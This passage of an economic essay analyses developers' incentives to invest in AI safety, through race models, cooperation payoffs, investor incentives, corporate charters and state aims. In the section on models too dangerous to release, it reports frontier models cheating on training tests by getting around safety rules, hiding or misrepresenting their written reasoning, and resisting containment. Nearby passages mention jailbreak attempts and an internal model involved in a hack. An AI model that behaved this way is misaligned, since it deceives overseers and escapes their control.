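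The calculation leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain exceeded $8 billion, the release would be worthwhile despite the risk, though the company would still spend too little on reducing the risk.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than they can pay. Insurance could in principle help, since an insurer would charge a careless developer more. But Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

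A more valuable company has more to lose. CBS News reports that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. If the company in the example were worth $2 trillion, its expected loss from a disaster would be $2 billion, and it would only break even on the release. It would have better incentives than a smaller rival, but it would still ignore four fifths of the damage.

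Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the focus on them is unsurprising. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes from a range of growth scenarios that society invests far too little in AI safety. Its estimates depend heavily on how much people dislike risk, so they are better evidence that spending is too low than of the size of the shortfall.

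### A race to build the first powerful AI

Competition can lead to too little safety even if developers would suffer from a disaster as much as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

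A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less teams can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 1, *e* is 0.4, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins one race in five. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, two things change:

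- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth *e* × *s*, so it gains 0.01 × 0.4 × *s*.
- In the fifth of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by 0.01, so it loses 0.01 × 0.2.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. The general formula is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With only two teams, each would win half the races anyway, so a team that cuts safety loses 0.01 × 0.5 and gains at most 0.01 × 0.4. Because the loss is larger than the gain, neither team cuts safety and the risk is zero.

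Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. With the same values of µ and *e*, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 52% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 35% | 60% |

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to work out when they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it lowers its safety enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. If *e* is 0.4, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.25, and a lead of 0.4 or more gives complete safety.

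More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 4, the chance of disaster then falls from 4% with two teams to 2% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. If every team's capability is public, the same increase in teams raises the chance from 10% to 22%.

The results depend mostly on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that there is one race with one winner. In the market for AI models, the runner-up also earns a lot of money, and developers release new models every few months, so customers can punish a careless release before the next one. The race model therefore probably overestimates the danger for ordinary products. It fits better if a small lead can grow into a permanent one. Anthropic seems to expect this, since it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless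 its AI helps to build the next AI.

The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a team can eliminate the risk by choosing *s* = 1. No developer of frontier models knows how to eliminate it, however much it spends.

### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treated safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each may expect to gain by being careless. Drug companies also want to reach the market first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures.

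To find out when companies will cooperate, they consider two companies that can each be careful or careless. Call one company's payoff *A* if both are careful, *B* if it alone is careful, *C* if it alone is careless and *D* if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful pays when

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *pC* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful (*A*) and 4 if both are careless (*D*). If only one is careful, it gets 0 (*B*) and its careless rival gets 12 (*C*). Each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both end up with 4 instead of 10. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will be careful still prefers 12 to 10. Now suppose customers or courts punish carelessness, and *C* falls to 8. Being careful is then the better choice if the probability that the rival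 is careful (*p*) is above two thirds. If a company that is careful alone also loses less, so that *B* rises to 2, the threshold falls to one half.

Five conditions therefore make cooperation more likely:

| Condition | Change in the formula | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies can check what their rivals do |
| Shared upside | *A* rises | Customers pay more for safe models |
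| Low exposure | *B* rises | A careful company falls only slightly behind |
| Low advantage | *C* falls | Fines cancel the profit from a hasty release |
| Shared downside | *D* falls | Accidents turn the public against the whole industry |

Repeated dealings also help, because companies can build trust and retaliate against those that break it. An industry can create some of these conditions itself. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation programs, one for nuclear power plants and one for chemical companies. People generally consider the nuclear program more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

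By late 2026 both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking for joint restraint. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic had published its own proposal for pacing development. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as meaning that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of its proposal only if the whole industry does.

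One would expect these statements from companies that want to cooperate but don't trust each other, but a company that planned to cheat would make them too. Anthropic's promise about evaluators is better evidence because the company will bear the burden alone, and because evaluators can tell rivals whether it is keeping the promise.

### Disasters that make money worthless

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that investors may encourage a company to be reckless, even though they would lose their money in a disaster. He imagined a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The company might fail and lose its investors' money, make them very rich, or change the world so much that money loses its value, either because AI makes everything abundant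 or because it kills everyone.

Selfish investors can ignore any outcome in which money is worthless, because no other investment would have served them better. Suppose a company can choose between two plans, each with a 10% chance of paying investors $5 for every dollar invested. The safe plan has a 90% chance of losing their money. The dangerous plan has a 10% chance of losing their money and an 80% chance of causing human extinction. If investors count only the outcomes in which humanity survives, the safe plan returns an average of $0.50 per dollar, while the dangerous plan has a 50% chance of success and returns an average of $2.50. Selfish investors would therefore refuse to fund the safe plan and be eager to fund the dangerous one.

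*James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* is a 2013 interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In it, Luke Muehlhauser objected that investors who fear a disaster can refuse to fund it. Miller replied with the analogy of a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilization. If one investor refuses to fund the digging, others will, and if one company doesn't dig, another will. Miller argued that each investor bears the risk either way and might as well share in the profit.

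In a reply printed with the chapter, Robin Hanson accepted this logic but called its assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely." Miller had imagined a single company that builds the whole system at once and remakes the world before anyone can react. Hanson expected a large industry in which each firm slightly improves a small part of the product. He added that private firms are more likely than public ones to undertake such projects, and that most private firms have a controlling shareholder, who would consider disasters that aren't reflected in a share price.

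Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless if an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, is unlikely enough, and that the history of technology favors Hanson. But he saw a significant chance that an AI could go from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it within days. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book, Hanson couldn't see how Miller's arguments implied that one such AI would overpower the rest of the world in weeks.

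Another weakness of Miller's result is that his dangerous plan turns failures into disasters without changing the chance of success. An AI that could kill everyone would have to be very capable, so a disaster seems more likely to replace a success than a failure. Suppose the dangerous plan turns the safe plan's 10% chance of riches into a 5% chance of riches and a 5% chance of extinction. Counting only outcomes without extinction, the average payment per dollar invested then falls from $0.50 to about $0.26, and even selfish investors prefer the safe plan.

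Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, reaches a similar result with a formal model. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper. Investors in the model buy AI stocks partly as insurance, because the stocks would pay well if AI took away the investors' other income. A 1% yearly chance of such an upheaval roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI stocks relative to that of other stocks. A higher risk of extinction reduces this premium, because the payout is useless if no one survives.

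Anthropic's stock market debut was a rough test of these ideas. The company warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares. The shares opened 34% above the $83 offer price and closed the day 17% above it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against profit, but the first day's trading showed no obvious sign of this.

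Buyers who reason like Miller's investors would behave this way, but so would buyers who don't believe the warning. Interest rates can help distinguish these explanations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that interest rates would be high if investors expected AGI to transform the economy, because companies would compete for money to invest. Rates would also rise if investors expected a catastrophe, because people would borrow money they never expected to repay. Yet in 2026 lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the debt behind Anthropic's chips, an ordinary rate for a company loan. Most of these lenders probably expect money to keep its value.

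Professional analysts also concentrate on less extreme outcomes. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats rogue AI as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and a loss of customers' trust. Investors who worry about these consequences do want some safety.

So far, Hanson's account has fit the industry better than Miller's. Several developers compete, buy their chips from others and sell each improvement as it comes. Miller was right that share prices don't penalize a company for risking extinction and that a single investor has no reason to hold back. Investors therefore do little to restrain companies, but there is no sign that they reward companies for choosing more dangerous plans.

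### Safety as a selling point

Customers give developers a much better reason to work on safety. A business that lets an agent into its accounts needs it to follow instructions, protect private data and stop when told to. Research on making models obey people therefore also makes them easier to sell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Safety researchers had helped to develop this method, which then became a central part of ChatGPT's training.

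The Morningstar analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. If customers believe that Anthropic's models are more reliable, an accident would cost the company more than it would cost a rival with a worse reputation. In that case, caution brings in revenue, contrary to the race model's assumption that it only slows a team down.

The market rewards safety only when buyers can judge it and would be harmed without it. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software because users can't evaluate the safety of either. Waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn which systems are safe if the first accident might be catastrophic.

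When customers don't demand safeguards, companies sometimes add them only after lawsuits. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors a year after a bereaved mother sued it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he killed himself, sued OpenAI. The company launched parental controls about a month later. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since OpenAI may already have been planning the controls and was also under pressure from journalists and politicians. But ChatGPT was almost three years old by then, and OpenAI could have offered such controls much earlier.

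Lawsuits can correct harms that have an identifiable victim and cost less than the company is worth. They are much less useful against the disaster in the invented example, where the public's claim would be 20 times the company's value.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. This is the best evidence that a developer will give up revenue for the sake of outsiders. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into banks, hospitals and power grids.

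Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised them up to $100 million of free use and said it would offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

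The restriction probably cost Anthropic less than it might seem. The free use was worth less than 1% of the company's revenue that quarter. Lost sales were a larger cost, but Anthropic might not have been able to serve many more customers anyway, because chips were so scarce that spring. It also led its rivals in this area. In the race model with public information, a team with a large enough lead chooses total safety, because no rival can overtake it while it waits. Anthropic's behavior in April fits that prediction, so that behavior is weak evidence of what the company would do in a close race.

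Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It costs twice as much as the company's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and those that seem to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

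Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model then largely because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

This fits the condition Anthropic had set in April, but it also fits a company that wanted to sell its best product as soon as it could defend the decision. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable as soon as it safely could, so commercial pressure affected the choice of safeguards as well as the date.

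Safety stops being a selling point where these same safeguards inconvenience customers, because they mostly protect the possible victims of an attack. A biologist with a harmless question gets an answer from a weaker model, and a company that uses Fable has to let Anthropic keep its data for 30 days to detect misuse. Mowshowitz lists this data rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and a strong competitor. If the rule reduced that quarter's $17 billion of revenue by only 1%, it cost Anthropic $170 million.

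Anthropic had kept the rule anyway, so it was willing to give something up to protect outsiders. It may also have been protecting itself, since a major attack carried out with Fable would have damaged its reputation and invited regulation. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted, but if the company expected to escape the blame, only the first would still give it a reason to keep the rule.

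### Models too dangerous to release

The pressure is likely to grow as models become harder to control. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills reports that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

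The sources blamed two problems in particular. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests used in training, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Developers also check models partly by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

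Researchers with direct knowledge of the risks told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed the training of one recent model to improve security.

These employees know much more about the models than outsiders do, so their view of the danger deserves a lot of weight. Their fears about executives are weaker evidence, because they concern decisions nobody had yet made. When Axios published the report, both companies were still holding the models back, despite OpenAI's flat revenue and Anthropic's new shareholders.

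However, keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the externality. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, an outside website where developers share AI models. A developer also profits from an internal model, which can speed up its research and help it overtake rivals, but others would still bear most of the harm from a serious accident.

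A developer would face a harder test than Anthropic did in April if a competitor released a model that the developer had judged too dangerous to sell. The race model implies that the developer would soon release one too. If it held back for six months while losing customers, that would be much stronger evidence that something other than profit can determine how a developer treats risks to the public.

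## Company charters, founders' beliefs and state aims

A developer that holds back a dangerous model while its rivals sell theirs needs someone with the authority to forgo the revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote such authority into their charters. If that authority works, competition doesn't remove every developer that puts something ahead of profit, so the economic argument's fourth premise is too strong.

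### The case that only profit-seekers last

In 2024 some people who worried about AI safety argued that charters would make almost no difference. Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer that wants to influence AI has to stay at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and attract the best researchers.
2. Staying there takes so much compute that only big technology companies and very large investors can pay for it.
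3. These backers want a return. If Microsoft seriously expected a developer to withhold a model that cost billions, it would do better to give the compute to a less cautious company or to its own researchers.
4. Even a developer that cares mainly about safety therefore has to act as if it cared mainly about profit, and will drop any rule that gets in the way.

They added that a company may consist of little more than its compute and its researchers. Suppliers can redirect the compute and rivals can hire the researchers, so directors who insist on following the charter could end up in charge of a company that has neither.

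A developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities, is even easier to drop because the company's leaders can rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training a model whenever its safety measures weren't ready, partly because its competitors would have kept training theirs.

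One reply is that a company that abandons a public promise can lose its staff's trust and face lawsuits for misleading customers. These risks probably deter companies less when the promise is expensive to keep.

A better reply is that competition at the frontier is far from perfect. Investors have only a few frontier developers to choose from, so they may accept less than the maximum return. Suppose $100 invested in a developer would grow to $140, and the best alternative would return $110. The developer could spend almost $30 of its $40 gain on safety before the investor had reason to leave. Step 4 is therefore too strong. Investors require a return that beats their alternatives, and the amount left for other aims depends on how many equally good developers there are.

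### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI has had three legal forms:

| Year | Form | What backers could get | Who chose the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing, since they were donors | The directors themselves |
| 2019 | Company under the nonprofit's control | Up to 100 times their money in the first round | The nonprofit's directors |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary shares without a cap | The OpenAI Foundation |

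OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that donors had pledged $1 billion, and said that not owing anyone a return would help them focus on benefiting people. The nonprofit eventually collected about $130 million. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions, so they set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. An investor who put in $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

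On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). Many of them also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had fired him left the board.

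This is close to what the argument about shells predicts. A charter can give directors the right to fire a chief executive, but it can't make the staff stay. The episode is weaker evidence about safety in particular, because the directors never publicly explained what danger, if any, they were trying to prevent. Employees might have reacted differently to a specific warning.

Investors then began to make their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. Those who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion investment in 2025 that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

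OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint every director. One of its committees can veto decisions on safety.

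Investors therefore got the financial terms they wanted without getting control. The nonprofit kept control largely because state officials could enforce its charter. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the new arrangement restrains anyone much. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. If OpenAI's structure lowers the price investors will pay for its shares, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

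### Guardians who do too much

Critics of charters that appoint guardians for a company's mission mostly expect those guardians to give in to investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that guardians can also overreach, harming both the investors and the mission. Nobody can remove them for bad judgment, and their pay can't be tied to results because "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure.

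Their main example is an ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of eleven on which nine directors chose their own successors and had authority over the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli producer, because it objected to sales in the occupied territories. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the producer the right to sell the ice cream there forever, the opposite of what the directors wanted. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

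Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, since Altman stayed and the most safety-minded people eventually left. This claim is harder to establish, because some of them might have left anyway, and nobody knows what Altman would have done if the board had not acted.

Their paper also argues that guardians at one or two companies do society little good, because companies without guardians will take any profitable opportunity the others refuse. Even a charter that holds against investors may therefore affect who builds a system more than whether anyone builds it.

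### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's founders chose the company's structure deliberately. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted that structure, says the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of building and running advanced AI responsibly so that people benefit in the long run. In Delaware, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this requirement, so a member of the public harmed by an AI system cannot use it.

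Most of the protection therefore has to come from the people who control the company. After the listing in November 2026, power was divided like this:

| Holder | Power | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | The founders and employees, acting together |
| The seven founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
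| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | They gain influence if the founders' share lapses |
| Suppliers such as Amazon and Google | Contracts, but no general votes | Their shares usually gain votes if sold to an outsider |

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They don't manage the company or set its strategy. In late October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good group to govern a company, but not like one designed for AI safety.

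Anthropic announced in April that directors chosen by the trust now outnumbered the others. But loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

People have argued for years about whether investors could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman complained that stockholders apparently could, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and approve of it, because guardians who can lose their positions have a reason not to go too far. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing contained no such power, so it must have been in the trust agreement, which is secret.

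The listing seems to have moved this power from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support, but he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

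Investors evidently didn't insist on control. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Many buyers were used to such terms, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Backers do demand returns, as the 2024 argument assumes, but they will leave the votes to founders they expect to deliver those returns.

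Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. The pledge reduces the founder's personal interest in the share price but gives the founder's charities a large one. If a cautious decision cut the price by 10%, a founder who kept the pledge would personally lose about $400 million and the charities about $1.6 billion. The charities' loss may matter more to someone already that rich, so an altruistic founder can want a high share price as much as a greedy one does.

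Contracts may limit the directors more than votes do. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that suppliers without votes still have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to apply pressure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Directors who wanted to pause would still have to pay for these leases. The company kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale and has some $71 billion of commitments due within a year, so they could pay for a while, but over several years they would need customers.

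The trust's directors are not publicly known to have blocked a profitable decision against the founders' wishes. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview shows that the company will sometimes give up sales, but its founders appear to have wanted the restriction too. Until the trust and the founders disagree over a decision with a lot of money at stake, the founders' beliefs are the best predictor of Anthropic's behavior.

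### Investment before there was revenue

Beliefs also explain much of the early investment in large models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting the next word, depends on the compute used to train it. If *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute, they found roughly

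*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and the trend held over many such steps. Four of the paper's authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, are among the seven Anthropic founders listed in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The formula did not predict sales. To expect revenue from an 11% reduction in a model's loss, an investor had to believe that better predictions would produce useful abilities and that people would pay for them. Altman said in 2019 that he had no idea how OpenAI would make money, and that the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it. The company advised investors in its documents to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

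In January 2023 Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, about 350 times the company's 2022 revenue, which You and Bye put at $28 million. ChatGPT was two months old and had attracted an enormous number of users, but it had earned almost nothing.

This may still be profit-seeking, since Microsoft wanted a return and thought it likely enough to be worth the money. But it limits what a forecaster can predict from prices and accounts. Google had more money, chips and researchers than OpenAI, and its staff had in 2017 invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses. OpenAI still trained GPT-3 before Google had a comparable model, mostly because OpenAI's leaders were more confident that larger models would perform better. Google caught up within about two years, so that confidence probably affected when such a system was built and who built it first more than what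 kind of system companies built.

Belief can also support a company that refuses to sell anything. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligent AI. By April 2025 it had raised $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion. Raising $3 billion is a lot for a company without revenue, but the money would pay for only about three weeks of the compute that OpenAI planned to buy in 2026.

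A rich patron can let a developer build more than its revenue would support. You and Bye report that every specialized developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including Elon Musk's xAI, had annualized revenue below $1 billion when last measured. xAI still built some of the world's largest data centers. But it decided to rent one of them in full to Anthropic, as one would expect if compute tends to go to the developers that have customers. The premise that competition removes other developers seems more plausible over five years than over one.

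### Open models and free proofs

Some companies give away models that cost them a lot to develop. DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Competing cloud companies could offer R1 to their customers without paying DeepSeek anything.

Other developers have a commercial reason to release open models. Alibaba's free models, for example, encourage people to rent its computers. When Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which future models it opened.

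DeepSeek is a better candidate for a real exception, because it had neither a cloud business nor a social network to support. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open release was more about culture than commerce. He said in the same interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, that a company's lasting asset is its team, and that researchers find it rewarding when others build on their work. Open release is therefore also a recruitment strategy, and it gives up little if rivals would soon have caught up anyway. R1 made DeepSeek world-famous within a week, and the company also sells access to its models.

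An open release costs the leading company much more than it costs a company just behind, since few customers pay extra for the second-best model. DeepSeek's openness while it was catching up therefore fits both explanations. If DeepSeek took a clear lead and still published its best model, it would give up a lot of money, and recruitment would be a much less convincing reason for doing so.

Developers also spent compute on mathematics in 2026, although new theorems bring in no money apart from the occasional prize. In October OpenAI published proofs of several famous conjectures, which it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One of them, about how sharply waves can focus, had been open since 1991.

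The expense may have been small, however. If a proof took 1,000 H100 chips a full month at the March rental price of $2.35 an hour, it would cost about $1.7 million, compared with around $8 million for a 30-second Super Bowl commercial. A hundred proofs at that price would use a third of a percent of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. The proofs impress customers and recruits, and the training behind them may also improve a model's reasoning in work that people pay for. OpenAI published the wave proof on October 26, the day Anthropic filed to go public, though the timing may be a coincidence.

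Many of the researchers surely care about the mathematics. But their employer has not yet had to choose between a theorem and a lot of revenue, so the proofs are little evidence of which it would prefer. OpenAI faced that kind of choice with Sora and chose the revenue.

### Governments as customers and sponsors

Governments buy technology for reasons other than profit, and their early purchases can create an industry. In 1962 the US government bought practically every integrated circuit that American companies made, at about $50 each, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. Manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and by 1968 the price was $2.33. By then a civilian market, which financed Moore's law, had grown out of the military one, and the government's share of purchases had fallen to 37%.

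Companies first developed frontier language models for civilians, and the US military later became a fairly small customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles, so its spending influences robots and weapons more than it influences general models.

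A government can also pressure a developer in ways that ordinary customers can't. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic sued. The direct loss was small, but the sanctions threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that supplies the military.

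The refusal is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk money for a principle, since they couldn't have known how much it would cost. Anthropic turned out to be able to afford it. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend, and You and Bye report that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter.

China's government plays a larger part in directing research. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024, a state fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The large American cloud companies were expected to invest that much about every three weeks in 2026, but the fund can support chip makers through years of losses that would drive private investors away.

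State purchases in China can also give companies data that is more useful to them than money. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts with police forces. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later developed more software for commercial customers as well. Data the government collected for surveillance thus made civilian products cheaper to develop.

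State aims can also slow a company down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei rather than Nvidia. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. A company free to choose by price and performance would probably not have tried Huawei's chips, but China's government had a reason to encourage their use, because American export controls could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips at any time.

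### Why rivalry can outlast profit

A private investor stops paying for a project when its expected revenue, *R*, is less than its cost, *C*. A government that fears falling behind a rival may cover the difference if

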